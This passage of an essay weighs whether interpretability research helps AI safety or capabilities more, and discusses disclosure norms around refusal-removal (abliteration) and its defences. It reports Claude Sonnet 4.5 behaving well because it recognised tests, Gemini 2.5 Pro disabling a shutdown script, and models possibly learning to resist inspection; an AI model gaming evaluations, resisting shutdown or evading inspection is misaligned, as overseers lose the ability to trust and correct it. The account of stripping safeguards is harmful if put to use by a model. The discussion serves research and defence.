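Capability researchers have sometimes been quick to use interpretability findings. H3 came out in the same year as the paper on induction heads, and DuoAttention came out half a year after the discovery of retrieval heads. Researchers were already steering language models in 2023, but the best-documented use of steering in a pre-release safety audit dates from 2025.

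This comparison is less damning than it looks, because a safety method can't be applied before the behaviour it targets exists, whereas developers always want faster and cheaper models. The 2025 audit used steering because the model had learned to recognise tests, a problem that had only recently become serious. Safety teams inside AI companies also get access to new models earlier than outsiders do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, attributes part of the success of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic to being among the first to study the internals of new models.

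Companies also have commercial reasons to want interpretability that don't depend on making general-purpose AI more capable. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions explaining decisions where the law requires it and understanding patterns in DNA and protein data that biologists can't currently interpret. A bank that buys an explanation tool brings money into the field without necessarily bringing dangerous AI closer, though such tools might do so indirectly by making AI more useful and therefore more profitable to develop. Hendrycks has similarly argued that companies are more likely to deploy a system that people consider safe, so even work that improves only safety could bring some risks forward.

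A useful dataset would list the field's main findings and record when a developer first used each one to test or protect a model, and when a developer first used it to design or train one. Published papers can supply some of the dates, but only the companies know the rest. The dataset would also need to record when the relevant safety problem first appeared, or safety teams would look slower than they are.

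### How much understanding safety requires

Soares's timing argument assumes that safety needs much deeper understanding than capabilities do. For some goals, this is clearly true. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model contained a deceptive mechanism, equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would have recognised it. After the search, the chance is

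(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

The team has learned very little. Examining 90% of the computations would lower the figure to about 1.1%, but no current method can examine nearly that much of a large model.

Finding a problem is much easier than ruling one out. If the same team had found the mechanism in the first 30%, it could have stopped looking. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted goals of this easier kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now looks for useful applications on the way to safe advanced AI. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. One task is to discover a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

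Disappointment with SAEs was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and mostly measured how accurately they reproduced activations. It later concluded that it should have tested them on practical tasks much earlier. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. SAEs were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

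If shallow methods are enough for valuable safety work, safety benefits don't have to wait for the deep understanding that Soares expected to be dangerous. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach sacrifices the field's main purpose, because researchers who have to beat simpler methods on a measurable task will choose whatever wins, even if it explains nothing. The objection is most serious for future models that might deceive a simple probe. It is weaker for present models, where DeepMind's team is probably right that people learn faster when a test can prove them wrong.

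Practical work can also produce insights useful for capabilities. In one project that the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. After "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. When the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when it should go back, they recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This suggests that training for reasoning partly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, which would interest anyone trying to make that training cheaper.

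Researchers could compare how deep an understanding safety and capabilities work need by recording the simplest explanation that would have been enough for each known success. Attention sinks would score low on depth, since one simple observation about softmax was enough. A list of 50 such cases would show whether safety successes tend to need deeper explanations than capabilities successes, at least for current models.

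### Safety improvements in practice

In an August 2025 essay, Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, could name several ways interpretability had improved models but no success story in safety. His example is GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or guided the fix.

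Potts's two tallies are not quite comparable. Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability when it led to a better model, but not when it explained the flattery. This is partly justified, because many of the informal studies that improved models did look at attention patterns. But using a broad definition for capabilities and a narrow one for safety makes the field look worse for safety than it is.

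A much better example came the next month, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind's team, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

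The 8% is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because steering can weaken a model's safeguards by itself. DeepMind's team says that separating such side effects from the effect of hiding the test is a core difficulty. The result also depends on the vector, since several others stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't make it blackmail anyone. Still, the audit showed that the score of 0% was misleading, and the team points out that it is hard to build tests realistic enough to fool such a model. This is good evidence that interpretability has helped safety in practice, though it is less clear how much the finding changed what Anthropic released.

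Interpretability researchers have also contributed to safety without using a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. DeepMind's team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The researchers' training may have helped, but anyone with access to the reasoning could have done the same. Work like this is better evidence for hiring careful investigators than for the value of interpretability tools.

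Broader comparisons are less encouraging than the Sonnet audit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists scalable methods that beat black-box baselines at finding and fixing flaws as a research frontier, so its contributors evidently thought such methods did not yet exist. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which tools such as activation oracles gave AI agents investigating other models no clear advantage over agents that only sent prompts and read the answers.

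A randomised trial of audits would measure the benefit most directly. Researchers would train hidden faults into many models and randomly assign each model to a team that could use its internals or to one that could only talk to it, giving both kinds of team the same time and budget. If teams without access found the fault in half the models and teams with access found it in 70%, the trial would need about 90 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be very expensive with human teams but feasible with AI agents. Some of the faults should be ones that the model hides when it recognises a test, because the Sonnet audit suggests that access to internals helps most with those.

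## What to publish and what to withhold

Even if interpretability research helps safety more than capabilities overall, some results may do the opposite. Someone who makes a risky discovery can publish all or part of it, share it with selected people, or keep it secret. Researchers disagree about which should be the norm, partly because some worry most about attackers and others about faster progress in AI.

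### Positions on publishing

In forum debates in 2023, some researchers argued for publishing nearly everything. They said that because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, a published result would speed up interpretability much more than capabilities. They also saw little evidence that interpretability had helped capabilities.

Others preferred to judge each result separately. Under one proposal from April 2023, researchers would compare how much a result could help alignment with how much it could help capabilities. They would publish results with little capability potential widely and show the rest to a few trusted people and organisations first. A critic replied that nobody can make this comparison reliably, because the uses of an insight often become clear only years later. This objection is too pessimistic for some results, such as a method for cutting training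 costs, but it fits the induction heads paper quite well, since few readers would have guessed that it would inspire a new architecture within the year.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares encouraged researchers to keep quiet about any insight that could significantly advance the most capable systems. They would share it freely within a network of people from different organisations who had all promised not to use it for that purpose. Soares didn't want the field to close immediately, because it still needed openness to grow, and thought it much more important to stop open publication of direct capability research.

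A large network would struggle to keep a secret. If each of n members has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 39% for 50 members and 87% for 200. The network could probably delay the spread of results but not prevent it. Many interpretability researchers also work for companies that want to advance capabilities, so they would have to withhold results from their own colleagues.

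Barez and colleagues favour openness with exceptions. They call responsible disclosure essential, and want researchers to weigh the harm from publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour and to withhold them when warranted. Anyone who finds a weakness in a deployed model should help the developer fix it before describing it publicly. Developers should test safeguards against adversaries who know exactly how those safeguards work. But Barez and colleagues reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research itself, because openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. However, they leave open when withholding is warranted, which is the hardest part of the decision, and cooperation with the developer is less useful when the developer can't fix the problem.

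### Whether a result helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a more detailed way to judge the risk of misuse. How much a paper helps attackers depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have acquired it anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from one another. Those who gain most are able to use it but probably wouldn't have acquired it otherwise, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

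Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a finding. Ten could discover it themselves, and another 90 could apply it after reading the paper, so the paper helps 90 people. If the team also releases a simple tool that 600 of the 1,000 can use, the paper and tool together help 590. Most of the added risk then comes from the tool. Withholding it may only delay the problem, though, because a paper often prompts someone else to build one.

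How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will work on a solution once they hear of it, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A result can favour attackers even if both sides understand it equally well. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

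Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are harder to change than code. They don't count the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so finding that publication would make misuse worse isn't enough to justify withholding a result. Their framework mostly concerns deliberate attacks and doesn't settle Soares's worry about capabilities.

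Shevlane and Dafoe's most demanding rule is that researchers should ignore whether another team will soon publish the same thing, or whether earlier papers already contain most of it, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This makes sense for rival teams, because otherwise each of five teams could publish on the grounds that the other four will. It is less convincing for earlier papers, which are already public and so do lower the marginal risk of a new one.

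### Flaws in models that people have already downloaded

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) describes a strong consensus in software engineering and cryptography that openness is the best guarantee of security. Openness suits software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Researchers therefore usually warn the software's maker, wait for the patch and then publish.

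Open-weight models differ in who runs the flawed copy.

| | Ordinary software | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the flawed copy | Mostly the potential victims | The developer | Anyone, including the attacker |
| How a fix spreads | Users install an update | The developer changes its own servers | Through the next model, if people choose it |
| What happens to old copies | Most disappear as users update | The developer can withdraw them | They stay available |

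A company wants to patch a flaw in its payroll software, but someone who wants a model without safeguards will just run an old copy. Even perfect automatic updates wouldn't help, because the attacker could switch them off. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* also notes that developers can't monitor how people use released weights. The Combating Terrorism Center article on guardrails points out that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what.

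A 2003 discovery about locks is a better comparison than a software bug. A computer security researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key, and saw no fully effective fix except replacing the whole system. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think the two sides disagreed because each judged the case by the habits of its own profession.

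Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model can still help developers avoid it in the next one. Unpatched copies of the old model also become less dangerous as better models appear. The defensive benefit therefore depends on whether developers act on the warning before they release a more capable model.

Sometimes defenders can act on a warning without knowing the method behind the attack. In early December 2026, eight technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to newer encryption standards after advances in code-breaking, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* (2026). The newer standards already exist, so organisations can switch to them without knowing how anyone would break the old ones. But someone trying to make a model's refusals harder to bypass usually has to know what makes the current ones fail.

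### The 2024 refusal paper

In the ethics statement of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues wrote that anyone working on getting past refusals has to ask whether the work enables new harms. People already knew that further training could remove safeguards from open models. The new method was simpler and cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, so the team accepted that it "marginally lowers the bar", but they didn't think it substantially changed the risk of releasing weights. They also argued that policymakers need to know how fragile safeguards are, because more capable models could soon make misuse a serious danger.

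The claim about earlier knowledge was correct. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models* (January 2024) had warned that training even on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards, and that no available countermeasure was guaranteed to prevent this.

The word "marginally" fits skilled attackers better than hobbyists. The US public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered models whose safeguards people had removed in other ways. Some of the uploaders would surely have used another method, and the site has grown since 2024, but many people clearly preferred the new method once they had it. The paper and the tools that followed reached many people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone.

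Some of the resulting models have obvious criminal uses. According to 何, one uploader advertises that a version of GLM-5.3 has been successfully tested at producing ransomware and software that records a victim's keystrokes. The developer of the removal tool Heretic says in the same article that most demand comes from legitimate research, but nobody has published figures that would show whether this is true.

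The finding has also helped defenders. One defence is to train models to give refusals with detailed explanations, which resist abliteration. Another is Decoy Direction Optimization, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which a developer applies to a model's weights after training. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, reports that it cut the success rate of the standard attack on Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8%, and kept it below 10% across six model families. Finding the right changes took 30 to 450 times less computation than with defences that require further training. Heretic's success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%, a large improvement, though a determined user could still sometimes succeed.

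Auditors also benefit from methods for removing refusals. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), developers of open models typically test only the version with its safety training intact before release. An attacker will remove that training. A tester who removes the refusals first can measure what the model is able to do, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

Most of this benefit has not yet reached the public. Two years after the paper, Tech Against Terrorism knew of no open-weight developer that had convincingly demonstrated a solution, so misuse spread faster than defences.

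In Stokel-Walker's November 2026 article, Arditi said he felt "a bit torn". He favours a middle way in which people could customise a model without removing every safeguard. That is a sensible aim for models that developers haven't released yet, but it can't change the copies that already exist.

### Whether withholding the paper would have changed much

Withholding the paper would probably have delayed abliteration without preventing it. Two members of the team had posted early experiments on refusal on a public forum in 2023, and other groups had already published related ways to weaken or strengthen refusals. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, a team deciding whether to publish should ignore how close rivals are to the same result, though this still matters when assessing afterwards what difference the decision made.

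A one-year delay would have prevented little serious harm, because the open models of 2024 were much less capable than those of 2026. To prevent more, secrecy would have had to last until models like GLM-5.3 arrived, and attackers could still have used further training instead. People working on defences and audits would also have started later. The main benefit of secrecy would have been a smaller supply of ready-made models, but only if nobody else had published for two years.

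Publication therefore looks like the right decision, though the ethics statement underestimated how many people would use the method. The team could perhaps have done more by asking developers to commit to testing their next models against the method. Leaving out technical details would have achieved less, since the paper's title gives the central finding and a capable reader could reconstruct much of the rest.

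### What companies and independent groups hold back

The leading AI companies publish a lot about how they study models but usually keep the tools for their best models private. In 2023 Anthropic said that it generally doesn't publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. This rule is hard to apply to interpretability, where a single result may improve both safety and capabilities.

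Google DeepMind has published disappointing results as well as tools. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its review of papers and could impose a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The reported reason was mainly competition.

OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 in 2024. It published the method and let people browse some of the features, but it released full autoencoders only for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In an early experiment with withholding, OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for several months because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the students' side of the argument borrowed heavily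 from computer security, where researchers typically delay publication by about a month.

Independent groups more often publish the paper and code together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a typical recent example, links to its code and acknowledges in its ethics statement that people could use similar techniques to suppress refusals. The statement says the work reduces this risk by focusing on analysis instead of deployment, using existing datasets and stressing how brittle this kind of control is. These measures avoid creating new harmful material, but they don't limit what a reader can do with the method.

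None of the three companies appears to have published specific criteria for deciding which interpretability results to publish. When one of them doesn't publish a result, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was safety, commercial advantage or a lack of time to write it up.

### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with short justifications. One item asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors should mention any direct path to harmful use, and consider harm that could arise when the technology is used correctly, when it gives wrong results and when it is misused. The guidelines suggest remedies such as restricting release or publishing defences along with attacks. Authors needn't speculate about foundational work. For example, they don't have to point out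 that a generic way to train networks faster could also help people make deepfakes.

Another item covers safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse, but not for findings. A team that discovers how to weaken the safeguards of existing models but releases no model or dataset could therefore answer that the item doesn't apply.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, answered "No" to both items. The paper studies attention heads that attend to the previous token, in models with at most 410 million parameters. Trott explained that the paper doesn't discuss wider social effects at length and that its outputs are unlikely to be misused. That seems right, and a longer answer wouldn't have made anyone safer.

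Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) made a more debatable choice in *ScopeSAE*. They answered "Yes" on social impact, but wrote that they foresaw no direct negative effects because their method works on models already public and enables no new harmful applications. They marked safeguards as not applicable because they released only code. Yet in one experiment they turned features for harmful behaviour up as well as down. The altered answers won 62.9% of comparisons with these features turned down and 35.7% with them turned up.

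The danger from this experiment is tiny, since the main model has only a billion parameters and strong steering soon made its text incoherent. But the models' public availability is still a weak justification for publishing. Nobody can restore a public model's safeguards once they are removed, so availability is a reason to think harder about misuse.

Authors also fill in checklists late, when they submit a finished paper that is often already online, and by then they have little reason to reconsider. For interpretability papers, it would be more useful to ask whether the result makes it easier to weaken a safeguard and, if so, whom the authors told before publishing. Most authors could answer "no", and reviewers could concentrate on the other papers.

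### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of how these networks work in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third showed that both had missed something. If the first team had kept its work private, its members might still believe their original explanation. In safety work, an error like that could lead a company to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

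Secrecy also makes tools improve more slowly. A reply to Soares compares interpretability with cars and programming libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. Its writer would accept capabilities being six months further ahead if everyone could then easily look inside their models. If what matters is the time left to prepare, that trade is worthwhile only if the better tools bring adequate safety methods more than six months sooner. Nobody knows whether they would, but a closed group of 50 people would almost certainly improve the tools more slowly than the whole field.

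Withholding research also affects the distribution of power. A company that hides a cheaper way to train models can still use it, so its secrecy slows down only its competitors. The network Soares proposed avoids this because its members also promise not to use what they learn to advance the most capable systems. When a company withholds a capability insight on safety grounds, outsiders should ask whether it has made the same promise. Another objection, raised in a reply to Soares, is that voluntary restraint removes the most cautious people from the race, so the least cautious could end up making the fastest progress.

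Barez and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable models may learn from published interpretability methods how researchers inspect them, and then represent information in ways that resist inspection. Keeping the methods secret from everyone would be drastic. A developer could instead leave such papers out of its training data, although it would miss some copies and summaries, and a model with web access could still find the papers.

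Together, these drawbacks are a good reason to publish by default and require a specific argument for withholding. "Someone might misuse this" isn't specific enough, because it applies to almost every result about steering.

### A decision procedure

A research team could combine the advice from these sources into five questions:

1. Who could do harm with the result, and would it noticeably speed up capability progress? If the team can't describe a plausible path to either, it should publish.
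2. What does the result add to work that is already public? The team should count earlier papers but ignore what rivals may publish later.
3. Can a fix reach the systems at risk, and do the people running them want it?
4. Which parts do defenders need, and which parts mainly help attackers? The team should consider the finding, the measurements, the code and any easy tool separately.
5. Who sees the withheld parts first, and when will the team reconsider?

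In one hypothetical case, a team discovers that a harmless-looking control in a company's hosted steering service makes the model answer dangerous requests. In another, a team finds a cheap way to remove the safeguards from a very capable open-weight model after every known method had failed.

| Question | Hosted steering service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who could misuse it? | The service's customers | Anyone able to run the model |
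| What does it add? | The name of one damaging control; the general problem is already public | A great deal, because earlier methods fail |
| Can a fix reach the systems at risk? | Yes, the company can remove the control | No, only future models |
| What do defenders need? | All the details, to look for similar controls | The warning and test results; the method itself if they are building a better defence |
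| Decision | Tell the company, wait for the fix, then publish everything | Publish the warning and measurements; give the method to developers and vetted defence researchers |

The steering case is close to an ordinary software flaw. The team should set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, so that the company can't postpone publication forever by failing to act.

The open-weight case is much harder. Announcing that a weakness exists prompts other people to look for it, so the method may not stay private for long. But a few months would let other developers test unreleased models, and without the announcement, people would go on trusting a safeguard that doesn't work. The team should reconsider withholding the method when a defence is available or someone else publishes it, since secrecy after that would only hinder defenders. If the model were no more capable than those of 2024, or if further training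 already easily removed its safeguards, the team should publish in full.

When a result mainly speeds up training, there is no flaw to fix, so the third question doesn't help. The team would have to compare the likely gains in safety and capabilities, and could use Soares's network if the gain in capabilities looked much larger.

Whoever applies the procedure should have little to gain from the result. Academics build careers on publications and companies profit from secrets, so both have reasons to give the answers that suit them. A reviewer from another organisation, with no stake in the paper and a week to reply, would cost little compared with the research. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted the field to develop disclosure policies through a process that people accept as legitimate. A record of these reviews, including cases where the reviewer turned out to be wrong, would give the field a starting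 point.
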